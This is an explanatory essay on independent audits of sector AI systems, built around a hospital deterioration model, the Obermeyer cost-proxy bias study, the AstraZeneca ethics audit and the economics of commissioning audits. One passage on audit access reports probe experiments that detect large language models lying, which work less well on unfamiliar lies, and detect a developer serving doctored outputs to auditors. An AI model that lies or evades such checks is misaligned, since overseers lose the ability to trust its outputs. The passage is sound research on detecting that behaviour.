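# Independent audits of AI systems in particular sectors: when and why organisations commission them, and who should carry them out

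## What an independent AI audit is

An independent AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of how an organisation manages its AI, by a body that did not build or sell the system and does not use it. The auditor judges against criteria written beforehand and reports a conclusion. Hospitals, employers, banks, police forces and public agencies sometimes commission such audits, either by choice or because a law requires them. The field is young, and its terms are not settled. In interviews for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), firms that sell this kind of work told the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of UK regulators, that AI assurance has no universally agreed definition.

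Suppose a hospital has bought a model to flag inpatients at risk of sudden deterioration. The model uses vital signs and blood results to score each patient, and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold. The vendor advertises that it catches 80% of the patients who go on to deteriorate. But the vendor measured that figure on records it chose from other hospitals, and it earns money if the buyer believes the result. The hospital can count alerts and outcomes on its own wards, but it may be unable to inspect the model itself, and the managers who signed the contract would rather not learn that they chose badly. The figure could be wrong even if everyone involved is honest. An outsider could check whether the 80% holds for this hospital's patients, whether the alerts come early enough to help, whether the model misses more women than men, and whether anyone would notice if its performance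 got worse.

### Assurance, evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

Assurance is the broadest of these terms. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses it for ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of an AI system, and includes developers, deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) and outside firms among those who do the work. In this sense, the vendor's test report and the hospital's monthly count of missed patients are both assurance.

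*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is about the companies that build the most advanced general models, but its terms also apply to AI systems in particular sectors. It uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation operating it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. Running the model on last year's records to compute the share of patients it catches is an evaluation, and checking the vendor's claim that it catches 80% is verification.

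An audit adds criteria and a verdict to an evaluation. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000 (International Organization for Standardization, 2020) defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils requirements that exist before the audit starts. The hospital's requirement might be that the model catches at least 75% of deteriorating patients on the hospital's own records, with no more than four false alarms for each true one. If the model catches 71%, an evaluator reports that figure, while an auditor also concludes that the model fails the requirement. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adds that a criterion must let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence, which rules out "the model is fair" unless it is defined more precisely.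 The paper also distinguishes audits, which end in a verdict, from impact assessments, which study whom a system could affect and how, and end in an open-ended list of risks.

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a product meets the requirements. ISO calls the same statement a "declaration" when the vendor makes it about its own product. An audit can find that a product fails the requirements, but a certificate is issued only if the product meets them. ISO notes that such a statement does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

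Accreditation, as the UK government describes it, confirms that an organisation can certify, test or inspect competently, impartially and consistently. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, has already accredited the certifier BSI to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 from ISO (2025), sets requirements for certifiers that accreditors can use as their criteria. If BSI certifies the hospital, then BSI has examined how the hospital manages AI and UKAS has examined BSI, but neither has measured how many deteriorating patients the model catches.

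American health care uses "accreditation" differently from ISO. URAC, a US health care accreditor, offers hospitals and developers an "AI accreditation" that, according to its *Where innovation meets accountability in health care AI*, affirms that they conform to URAC's process and governance standards. In ISO's vocabulary, that is closer to certification.

### Checks by the vendor, the hospital and a third party

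ISO classifies checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. A vendor that tests its own model is doing a first-party check. If a hospital tests the model, the check is second-party, because the hospital has a user's interest in it. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the model.

An outside consultant who acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party check, and one whom the hospital controls is doing a second-party check. The categories also depend on what is being checked. If it is how well the hospital manages its AI, the hospital becomes the first party. ISO lists regulators who enforce product law as second parties because they represent the interests of users, although most people would call a government inspector independent.

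*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, lists steps for hospitals to take themselves: requesting the vendor's bias data and model cards (short documents on how a model was built and where it falls short), testing on local data, and running regular bias audits, which compare results across groups of patients. An organisation's own staff can start such checks earlier and see more than an outsider can. But *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, partly because organisations do them in different ways and rarely share the results. It also notes that an external audit that starts only after deployment may find a harm that has already spread.

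In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) prefers to call a product team's examination of its own product "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit. This is a sensible rule, and many exercises now called audits would need a different name under it.

A third party need not run every test itself. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the auditor examines tests the client has already done. They base their own framework on indirect verification, partly because auditors who run the tests end up judging their own work. But they concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, which looks like the bigger danger for the hospital's model. Its catch rate depends heavily on which patients the tester counted and how early an alert had to arrive, and an auditor can miss poor choices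 on both when the paperwork is in order.

### The model, the application and the organisation

An auditor can examine a model, the application built around it, or the organisation in charge. *Auditing large language models* (2023) separates model audits, which assess a model's capabilities and limits before anyone adapts it to a task, from application audits, which assess a finished product's purpose, legality and effects over time. Governance audits examine an organisation's procedures, incentives and lines of responsibility. The paper proposes governance audits of technology providers and describes audits of downstream developers as hard to carry out, because so many scattered actors build applications. In a sector such as health care, however, the deployer's management matters at least as much as the provider's, because the hospital decides who receives an AI system's alerts and what they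 do next.

The same system can pass a model audit and fail an application audit. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients deteriorate. The model flags 160 patients, including 40 of the 50, so it catches 80% and raises three false alarms for every true one. It passes a model audit that requires it to catch at least 75%. But the nurses on the wards are tired of false alarms and respond to only half the alerts, true and false alike. The system therefore brings early help to 20 of the 50 patients, or fewer if doctors had already spotted some of them. It would fail an application audit that required early help for most deteriorating patients.

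A certification can also cover an organisation's oversight of AI without covering the AI tools it uses. In 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring, and transparency and training. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that it does not validate or certify individual AI tools. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, was the first health network to earn it, according to its *HMH becomes first health system to earn responsible use of AI* (2026). The certificate is evidence about the network's oversight, and good oversight should make a bad model easier to catch, but it is not evidence that any particular model works. Healthcare Innovation's *First Organizations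 Earn URAC's AI Accreditation* reports that URAC attaches a similar disclaimer to its programme, whose first recipients were Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx.

The hospital's tool may run on a general-purpose model from another company. In that case, Brundage and colleagues argue, an audit of the downstream company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model as well. They also want sector-specific and deployment-level assessments, because they do not think the upstream audit is enough.

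### What independence means

ISO defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and distinguishes it from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An academic with a grudge against the vendor can be independent without being impartial. In practice, others can control an auditor by choosing the questions, funding the work, granting or refusing access, and deciding whether the auditor may publish.

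If the vendor asks the auditor to confirm the 80% figure on the vendor's own test records, the auditor can do so correctly and never find out that the alerts come too late. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define metrics and criteria themselves and to adjust the scope as problems emerge. Lam and colleagues want standardised public criteria, tied to a law or a standard, so that readers can interpret and compare the results. These demands conflict because fixed criteria, which stop a client from negotiating the questions in private, also limit the audit to what the drafters thought of. A fixed minimum that auditors can go beyond would probably serve the hospital best.

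On control and money, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, replace the usual yes-or-no test with a scale:

| Grade | Who controls and pays the auditor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operators review their own system |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party engages and pays |
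| 3 | An auditor whom another party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access |

They place most of today's third-party algorithm audits at grade 2. Lam and colleagues accept that arrangement only with strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. All six list an affiliation with BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, so they have a stake in the answer. Brundage and colleagues ask for disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

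A related worry is that auditors may sell other services to the organisations they audit. Many of the firms that the DRCF's members interviewed offer fixes for the weaknesses they find. This gives an auditor a reason to find faults if it hopes to sell a fix, or to overlook them if it supplied an earlier one.

The hospital's auditor will probably struggle to get access. The patient records belong to the hospital and the model belongs to the vendor, so the auditor needs both to cooperate. Diakopoulos treats black-box access, the ability to feed in cases and observe the outputs, as the minimum. White-box access adds the model's parameters, training procedures and source code. Assurance firms told the DRCF that access is especially hard to get when another company built the client's system. Some firms have the client write access into its purchase contract. Without such a term, the vendor can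 influence the audit by limiting access, even if it never alters the conclusions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the same problem for AI models generally, in which developers decide who gets access and on what terms, and researchers who test models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

An auditor with full access may still have too little data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) raises this point by treating access, data and computing power as resources to measure together. If the records contain only 50 deteriorating patients and the model catches 40, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval). For a minority group with ten such patients, of whom the model catches eight, the range is about 49% to 94%. An auditor could not tell from those records whether the model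 catches deterioration equally well in that group.

The right to publish matters because, if clients may withhold bad reports, someone who reads ten favourable ones cannot tell whether auditors carried out ten audits or thirty. Lam and colleagues observe that most auditing efforts publish neither outcomes nor procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. Brundage and colleagues would allow a summary or redacted version for the public, with the full report going to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

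### The report and who acts on it

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report set out the scope, the level of assurance (roughly, how much the auditor verified rather than took on trust), the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. Diakopoulos adds the thresholds, the questions the auditor did not ask, and any limits in the data. The hospital's report should therefore name the version of the model, the wards and the dates. The audited party should have a chance to correct factual errors but should not have undue influence over the conclusions.

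The conclusions also hold only for a limited time. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when they are no longer true. If the vendor retrains the model or the hospital changes its record system, last spring's catch rate applies only to the earlier system.

An audit produces information that other people have to act on. The auditor can report that nurses ignore half the alerts, but only the hospital can change the threshold or the staffing, and only the vendor can retrain the model. *Auditing large language models* also leaves action to the provider. A hospital that never decided what the model was for gives the auditor little to judge it against. There is a separate dispute about who should do the auditing, and the candidates include private firms, public bodies and academics.

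### Why the sector matters

Hospital software that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate is fairly easy to audit, because staff can see within days whether the patient did. Even so, if a nurse responds to an alert and saves the patient, the alert may look like a false alarm in the records. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so an auditor of hiring software may have to compare selection rates between groups instead of measuring accuracy. A bank sees repayment only on the loans it granted. Police records of crime depend partly on where officers were already patrolling, so they are a poor test of software that predicts where crime will occur.

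Tolerance for error differs just as much. Three false alarms for each true one may be acceptable on a hospital ward, where checking a false alarm takes a nurse a few minutes. With the same ratio in a face-matching system, police could stop three innocent people for every correct match.

Existing oversight is also uneven. Verma and colleagues note that health care has clearer and better-enforced documentation rules than AI development does, so auditors in health care know what paperwork to expect. US banks have used the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, though Lam and colleagues class the evaluations it requires as self-assessment. In 2024 the DRCF found that sector-specific standards for AI assurance were emerging only in high-risk uses such as biometrics and health care. Some firms it interviewed thought standards for particular uses would matter more than broad AI frameworks.

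The relationship between the deployer and the people harmed also differs by sector. A hospital whose model misses patients has to treat them when they get worse, so it has some reason of its own to find the fault. A rejected job applicant goes elsewhere, often without knowing that software scored the application, and the employer may never hear of the mistake.

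## The ethics and assurance work that comes before an audit

By the time an outside auditor arrives, someone has already decided what the AI system is for, bought or built it, and perhaps run it for a year. The audit depends on work the organisation should have done before then. It should have decided whether the system ought to exist and what it should optimise, listed the AI systems it uses, worked out whom each one affects, and set limits on error. It should also have tested the system, kept records, chosen the audit criteria and arranged the auditor's access. The order matters because an early mistake carries through the later steps. For example, a hospital can set error limits for a system, test it and document it thoroughly even if the system predicts the wrong thing.

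### Deciding whether to use AI, and what to predict

The first step is to decide whether an AI system is appropriate at all, because if it isn't, the later steps are unnecessary. The risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for this go-or-no-go decision, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) point out in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. Suppose the hospital is still deciding whether to buy its deterioration model. If its wards are so short of nurses that nobody could respond to the alerts, it should hire nurses instead. When nobody has made this decision, an auditor has no alternative to compare the system with.

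Before a predictive model can be built, someone has to turn its aim into a variable that exists in the data. A hospital database, for example, has no column for "needs help". *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reviews research on this step, which involves judgment and negotiation, and explains that past records show only the risk under past decisions. Suppose nurses have always watched patients closely after major surgery and caught trouble early. A model that learns from those records may score such patients as safe, but the hospital would be wrong to watch them less.

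The best-known example of a bad target is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

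But the Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the programme's cut-off, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

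The study's most quoted result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu describe this as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the figure comes from a simulation that did not change what the algorithm predicted. The researchers swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The swaps used the patients' actual conditions that year, which no forecast could have known. When the researchers trained new models on different targets, the Black share moved less:

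| What the model predicted | Black share of patients at or above the 97th percentile | Share of all costs those patients accounted for | Share of all active chronic conditions they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost still nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. But the patients selected this way accounted for less of the spending, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable for that reason.

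### Whether an audit can catch a wrong goal

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit that begins after an institution has fixed the objective may certify an unequal policy. The health-care algorithm mostly supports their argument. If the vendor had asked an auditor whether the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, it would have passed. The Society of Actuaries did a similar evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that basic checks cannot reveal that an algorithm has the wrong target. A person has to specify what the algorithm should predict and then assess it against that.

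Yet the 2019 researchers were outsiders too, and they examined an algorithm already in use across the country. They found the fault because they judged the algorithm by health instead of cost and had the medical records to do so. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis, and the manufacturer confirmed the result by repeating the work on 3.7 million patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84%. So an audit can find a wrong goal even after a system is in use, provided its scope includes the goal.

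Ragnedda and Ruiu want that scope to be routine. Auditors would ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, and why the proxies stand for the underlying social goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu believe this would have made it impossible to treat the difference between cost and need as a minor modelling choice. That seems optimistic, because the vendor could have truthfully replied that cost data are reliable and that the programme is partly meant to save money, and an auditor who only checked for a documented reason would have moved on. Asking about the proxy is useful if the auditor then tests it against the stated purpose, as the 2019 study did. If the hospital never decided whether it wanted to help the sickest patients or cut spending, the auditor can show the effects of each choice but cannot choose for the hospital.

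### Listing the systems and the people they affect

An audit needs a known system to examine, but *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) points out that it is not always clear that there is one. Staff who use a risk score every day may not think of it as an algorithm. The playbook therefore treats any quantitative information given to a decision-maker to inform a decision as an algorithm. It recommends interviewing people across the organisation, searching health records for words such as "score" and "predict", and making a senior executive responsible for the list of algorithms. Without that list, an auditor sees only the systems that managers remember or choose to show.

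Governments have struggled to assess the risks of their AI systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems that 70 public organisations were using or had used, 167 of them still experimental. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that the US tax agency has hundreds of AI uses and has not yet assessed the risks of some.

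The next step is an impact assessment of each system on the list. For the hospital's deterioration model, a careful assessment would cover the instruments as well as the software. The vital signs the model uses usually include blood oxygen, which pulse oximeters estimate from light that passes through the skin. The playbook cites research that found these devices performed poorly in Black patients. A hospital that knew this would tell the auditor to compare missed cases by race and check the oxygen readings. Otherwise the auditor has to guess which groups to compare, and with only 50 deteriorating patients, comparing every possible group would turn up some differences by chance.

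Organisations can use existing forms for this work. South Korea's government offers a self-checklist and an ethics impact assessment, which Vigeant, Tam and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide*. UNESCO has an ethical impact assessment that also covers whether adopting AI is justified. Filling in a form still requires the knowledge about oximeters, so the people who do it should include clinicians and, ideally, patients.

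### Setting tolerances and testing internally

Deciding how many errors to accept is partly an ethical choice. Suppose, as before, that 50 of 1,000 patients deteriorate and the model catches 40 of them with 120 false alarms. The hospital could lower the alert threshold and catch 45, but with 240 false alarms. That is 24 more false alarms for each extra patient caught, or two hours of nursing time if a check takes five minutes. The extra checks may well be worthwhile, but that depends on what else the nurses would be doing, which an auditor is badly placed to judge.

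The audit checklist in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) includes acceptance thresholds as well as the metrics and test data behind them. Without a threshold, an auditor can only report an error rate. If a hospital sets the threshold after seeing the results, it can choose one that the system already meets.

Internal testing should begin before anyone acts on the model. The hospital could run it silently for a few weeks, recording scores without showing them to nurses, and see which patients deteriorated under ordinary care. If it skips this step, an auditor who arrives a year later will have no earlier tests to verify and cannot collect that baseline, because nurses' responses to the scores will already have changed the outcomes. There is also little point in paying an outsider to confirm a failure that staff have already found, so the hospital should deal with known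 failures first. The playbook advises organisations to retrain an algorithm they find to be biased, or to suspend it if retraining does not help.

### Keeping records and choosing criteria

Verma and colleagues define auditability partly by whether the data, decisions and processes behind a system are available, accessible and traceable. For the hospital, this means being able to show which version of the model ran on which dates, who approved the threshold, and what the tests found. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) advises providers and deployers to maintain such evidence throughout a system's life and concludes that testing tools are not enough on their own. If a patient died in March and the vendor updated the model in April, an auditor without the March version or records of its scores could test only the updated model. Earlier audits are part of this evidence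 too. The framework that Carnegie Mellon researchers propose in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives its best rating only to teams with a comprehensive audit trail.

Audit criteria can come from a law, a technical standard, the organisation's own policy or a vendor's claim, but sometimes none exist. When the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national auditor, wanted to examine government algorithms, it found that the government had no framework of requirements that an algorithm had to meet in any event. The auditor wrote one in 2021, in consultation with many public bodies, and then used it to assess nine algorithms (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). A national audit office has the standing to write its own criteria, but a private firm that drafts them with a paying client is in a weaker position.

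Organisations often can't borrow a standard either. The UK government acknowledges that technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what requirements systems and their auditors should meet. Until that changes, much depends on the wording the client and auditor agree on. For example, "predicts costs equally well for Black and White patients" and "gives equally ill patients the same score" both sound like fairness criteria, but the 2019 algorithm would have met only the first.

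### Arranging access

Auditors usually ask for more access to the model, and companies usually resist. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho measured how much that access helps compared with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, then varied each probe's access to the model's internals, the number of queries it could use and its size.

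One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps. For all but the smallest probes, using more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the outputs, and the main difficulty is getting enough of them to average.

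The results were different for detecting a developer who cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to another input. A probe given only the final prediction did no better than chance, however much data or computing power it had. It did better when given the raw score behind the prediction, and better still with access to the model's inner layers.

The third job was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one inner layer helped more than a large increase in data. With that layer and 100 transcripts, probes scored 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without it, they scored 0.90 even with 3,000 transcripts. But probes that averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on scored only 0.67 on new kinds, so a lie detector that does well in the laboratory may fail outside it.

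For the hospital, these results suggest that an auditor who wants to check for bias should ask for more patient records before asking to see inside the model. An auditor who suspects that the vendor is supplying doctored outputs needs deeper access. The evidence is preliminary because the first two experiments used small models and synthetic data. Goyal, Cen and Ho also did not test the value of documents or logs, which may matter most in a sector audit. The researchers who studied the health-care algorithm could compare its scores with medical records to show that it was biased, but to explain why, they needed to know that its target was cost, which they could have learned from one line of documentation.

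Clients have several reasons to withhold access. The UK government lists commercial confidentiality, pressure to deliver products, and ignorance of the risks. Firms that do not know what an auditor needs may also fear that sharing too much will endanger their systems' security, so the consortium the government is convening to develop an AI assurance profession will map what information auditors require. The security fears have some basis, as Goyal, Cen and Ho note that people can extract training data from a model, or reverse engineer parts of it, just by querying it. Some clients, like the hospital's managers, would also rather not know what an audit would find.

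*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI within larger systems, notes that IT auditors and medical device auditors get full access despite similar concerns about intellectual property. Nearly 75% of the audits it reviewed were internal, and it suggests that this may be because insiders already have access. To limit what an outsider can take away, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends non-disclosure agreements for ordinary procedures, and secure rooms with time limits and monitored sessions for sensitive technical material. A hospital could use the same methods to protect patient records. If the hospital's contract with the vendor does not give the auditor access, the auditor may have to rely on the vendor's claims or report that the question remains open.

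### The AstraZeneca audit

The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca did much of this preparation before hiring an outside auditor. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes the experience. The researchers followed the company for 12 months, sitting in on meetings, reading working documents and interviewing 18 people. In November 2020, AstraZeneca had published principles that committed it to AI that is private and secure, explainable, fair, accountable and human-centric. The principles became the audit criteria. The company also wrote a compliance document and a guide for staff, and set up a board to review high-risk uses.

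The audit took place in the last quarter of 2021. AstraZeneca's internal audit department coordinated it, and an unnamed professional services firm carried it out. The firm reviewed the company's overall governance of AI and looked at selected projects in depth. It relied on interviews and sample documents, and did not examine source code, datasets or model outputs. This puzzled some employees, one of whom asked what checking the completeness of documentation had to do with AI. Mökander and Floridi defend the approach as a way to improve future systems without demanding proprietary data, but they accept that it cannot verify AI systems' effects over time.

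Even this fairly light audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, or roughly one person working full time for a year. Preparation took much more work. The company spent over six months formulating its principles and another year embedding them, and about four full-time staff coordinated its AI governance during 2020 and 2021. If they worked both years in full, that is about eight person-years, not counting the time of everyone they consulted. A smaller organisation would need less, but it should budget for preparation as well as the auditor's fee.

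The difficulties came mostly from unfinished preparation. AstraZeneca could not settle what counted as AI. One manager objected that his team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with standard statistics. The company ended up listing examples of what was in scope, such as automated tests that sorted patients into arms of a clinical trial, and what was not, such as a routine statistical test. The list was sensible, but it did not produce an inventory, so the auditors depended on the business to pick the projects they examined. An auditor in that position cannot tell whether the projects are typical or the best the company has.

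AstraZeneca's structure made matters worse. Its business areas ran their own governance and disagreed about what risk meant. Research staff thought of patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Staff in some parts of the company had still not heard of the compliance document when the audit was under way. Neither the auditors nor AstraZeneca could fully see how outside vendors had trained their systems, and one employee had asked a partner for the training data and failed to get it. Mökander and Floridi warn that a company that holds only its in-house systems to its principles may outsource its sensitive projects.

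The prospect of the audit helped by pushing managers to discuss the principles with their teams and pushing business areas to set up controls. The auditors avoided yes-or-no checklists, which can turn an audit into box-ticking, and found follow-up questions more informative. Although the case is good evidence of what such an audit involves, it is weak evidence on whether the audit works, because Mökander and Floridi did not try to measure whether any AI system improved, and AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.

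### When preparation is enough

Preparation sometimes makes an outside audit unnecessary, most clearly when the organisation decides not to use the system. Another case is a system whose errors are minor, quickly visible and harm mainly the organisation itself, such as software that forecasts how many meals a hospital kitchen will need. Kitchen staff will notice a bad forecast within a week and have every reason to fix it. An outside audit is more useful when the people harmed by errors cannot see them, as with rejected job applicants, or when someone outside the organisation has to rely on the result.

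Preparation can also be mostly for show. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that public bodies had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, and that only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public register. An organisation that wants to avoid scrutiny can complete an impact assessment for every system and rate them all harmless. Paperwork can also meet the rules yet omit the most important information. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, the US Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 AI inventory contained the required information but gave little detail on how the department's immigration enforcement tools perform.

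Adopting a well-known guide does not prove much either. Vigeant and colleagues had seven evaluators compare South Korea's guideline with one from the Coalition for Health AI, an American consortium. The American guide scored 4 out of 5 for its tools but only 2 for how far it had become established practice. The Korean one scored 3 for tools and 4 for established practice. These scores rate the guides rather than the hospitals that use them, but they show that a guide can offer good tools well before it becomes established practice.

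*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends judging readiness by records instead of policy statements, and scoring each area separately. An average can hide a serious weakness. For example, an organisation may have strong governance but no access to its vendor's documents, which was close to AstraZeneca's position on the systems it bought. It also helps to ask what the preparation changed. A hospital that has assessed 40 AI systems should probably be able to name one it dropped or a threshold it changed. If it cannot, someone outside the hospital should review its assessments before auditing its models.

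## Theory and experiments on paying an outsider to check

An outside audit may earn an organisation the trust of buyers, regulators, insurers or the public, and may reveal a fault before it does much damage. In return, the organisation pays a fee, gives up staff time, may have to delay a launch, shows an outsider things it would rather keep secret, and creates a document that a lawyer could later use against it. Simple economic theory can show when an audit is worthwhile. Experiments have tested two of the theory's assumptions, that people trust a system more once an outsider has approved it and that auditors go easy on clients who choose and pay them.

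### The hospital's decision

Suppose the hospital already uses its deterioration model and is considering an audit that would cost $60,000 in fees and staff time. Suppose also that 40% of such models are bad, and that a bad one would cost the hospital $300,000 if undetected. (The numbers in this and the other examples before the experiments are illustrative.) A strict auditor who fails 80% of bad models has a 32% chance of catching one. That is worth $96,000 on average, so the hospital gains $36,000 from the audit. A lenient auditor who fails only 20% of bad models has an 8% chance of catching one, which is worth $24,000, so the hospital loses $36,000.

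A hospital that only wants to find faults should want a strict auditor, and it does not need to show anyone the result. This motive can be strong. In defence and security, Imperial College London found that demand for AI assurance comes partly from a desire for the strategic and operational advantage that effective AI brings.

The risk of a lawsuit can make an otherwise worthwhile audit not worth commissioning. Suppose the strict auditor also wrongly fails 10% of good models, so that 38% of audits end in a bad report. Suppose too that a patient's lawyer has a one-in-ten chance of obtaining such a report, and that it would then cost the hospital an extra $1 million as evidence that managers knew of a problem. The expected cost is $38,000, slightly more than the hospital stood to gain from the audit. Fixing the fault promptly should reduce the risk, but a hospital that doubts it could afford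 the repair may prefer not to commission the audit.

Insurers are similarly tempted not to check. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* draws the lesson "Better not to know" from cyber insurance, where it says an insurer can face a negligence claim if it scans a client's network, finds a weakness and does nothing about it.

### How much trust a pass should earn

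For an organisation that wants to win trust, the value of a pass depends on how many systems are good to begin with and how often the auditor passes good and bad ones. Call the share of good systems q, the probability that the auditor passes a good one a, and the probability that the auditor passes a bad one b. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the chance that a system is good once it has passed:

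trust after a pass = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

Suppose that 60 of 100 systems are good (q = 0.6) and that the auditor passes 90% of the good ones (a = 0.9), which is 54 systems. If a strict auditor also passes 20% of the 40 bad systems (b = 0.2), then 54 of the 62 systems that pass are good, or 87%. If a lenient auditor passes 80% of the bad systems (b = 0.8), only 54 of the 86 that pass are good, or 63%. Without an audit, buyers would already put the chance that a system is good at 60%, so they learn almost nothing from the lenient auditor's certificate, even though it may look the same as the strict auditor's.

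| | Strict auditor (b = 0.2) | Lenient auditor (b = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after a pass | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Trust after a fail | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Average change in trust for a good system | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Average change in trust for a bad system | −0.30 | −0.01 |

A pass also adds little when buyers already trust nearly every system. If 95% of systems were good, a pass from the strict auditor could raise buyers' confidence in a system only from 95% to 99%.

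### Which vendors seek audits

Suppose that a vendor knows whether its system is good, that buyers see every audit result, and that sales rise in proportion to trust, reaching $1 million at full trust. A good vendor can expect a strict audit to add about $200,000 in sales, and will commission one if its total cost is less than that. A lenient audit would add only about $8,000. A bad vendor would not commission a strict audit, because it would lose about $300,000 from one.

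A vendor that knows no more than its buyers should not expect an audit to raise their trust on average, because a 62% chance of a modest gain is cancelled out by a 38% chance of a larger loss. Its reason for commissioning one would have to be to find faults or to meet a minimum level of trust that buyers require. If hospitals bought only systems they trusted at 80% or more, no vendor could sell without passing a strict audit, and even a bad vendor might commission one for the one-in-five chance of passing.

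Bad vendors have more reason to commission audits when they can hide the ones they fail. If buyers suspect nothing, a bad vendor can expect about $54,000 in extra sales from a strict audit, because a pass would raise its sales and a hidden fail would not lower them. If it hires five strict auditors who make mistakes independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one will pass it. If buyers knew that every vendor did this, they would put the chance that a system with a pass is good at only 69%. A public list of the audits that vendors have commissioned, including those they never released, would help more with this problem than stricter tests.

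### Why a voluntary market may supply too few

Audits matter most when buyers cannot tell good systems from bad. Economists call this a market for lemons. Suppose a good system costs its vendor $700,000 to build and run. If buyers' trust in it is 60%, it brings in only $600,000 in sales, so the vendor leaves the market. This lowers the share of good systems, which reduces trust further and drives out more good vendors. A strict audit would raise the vendor's expected sales to $800,000, enough to keep it in the market even if the audit cost $50,000.

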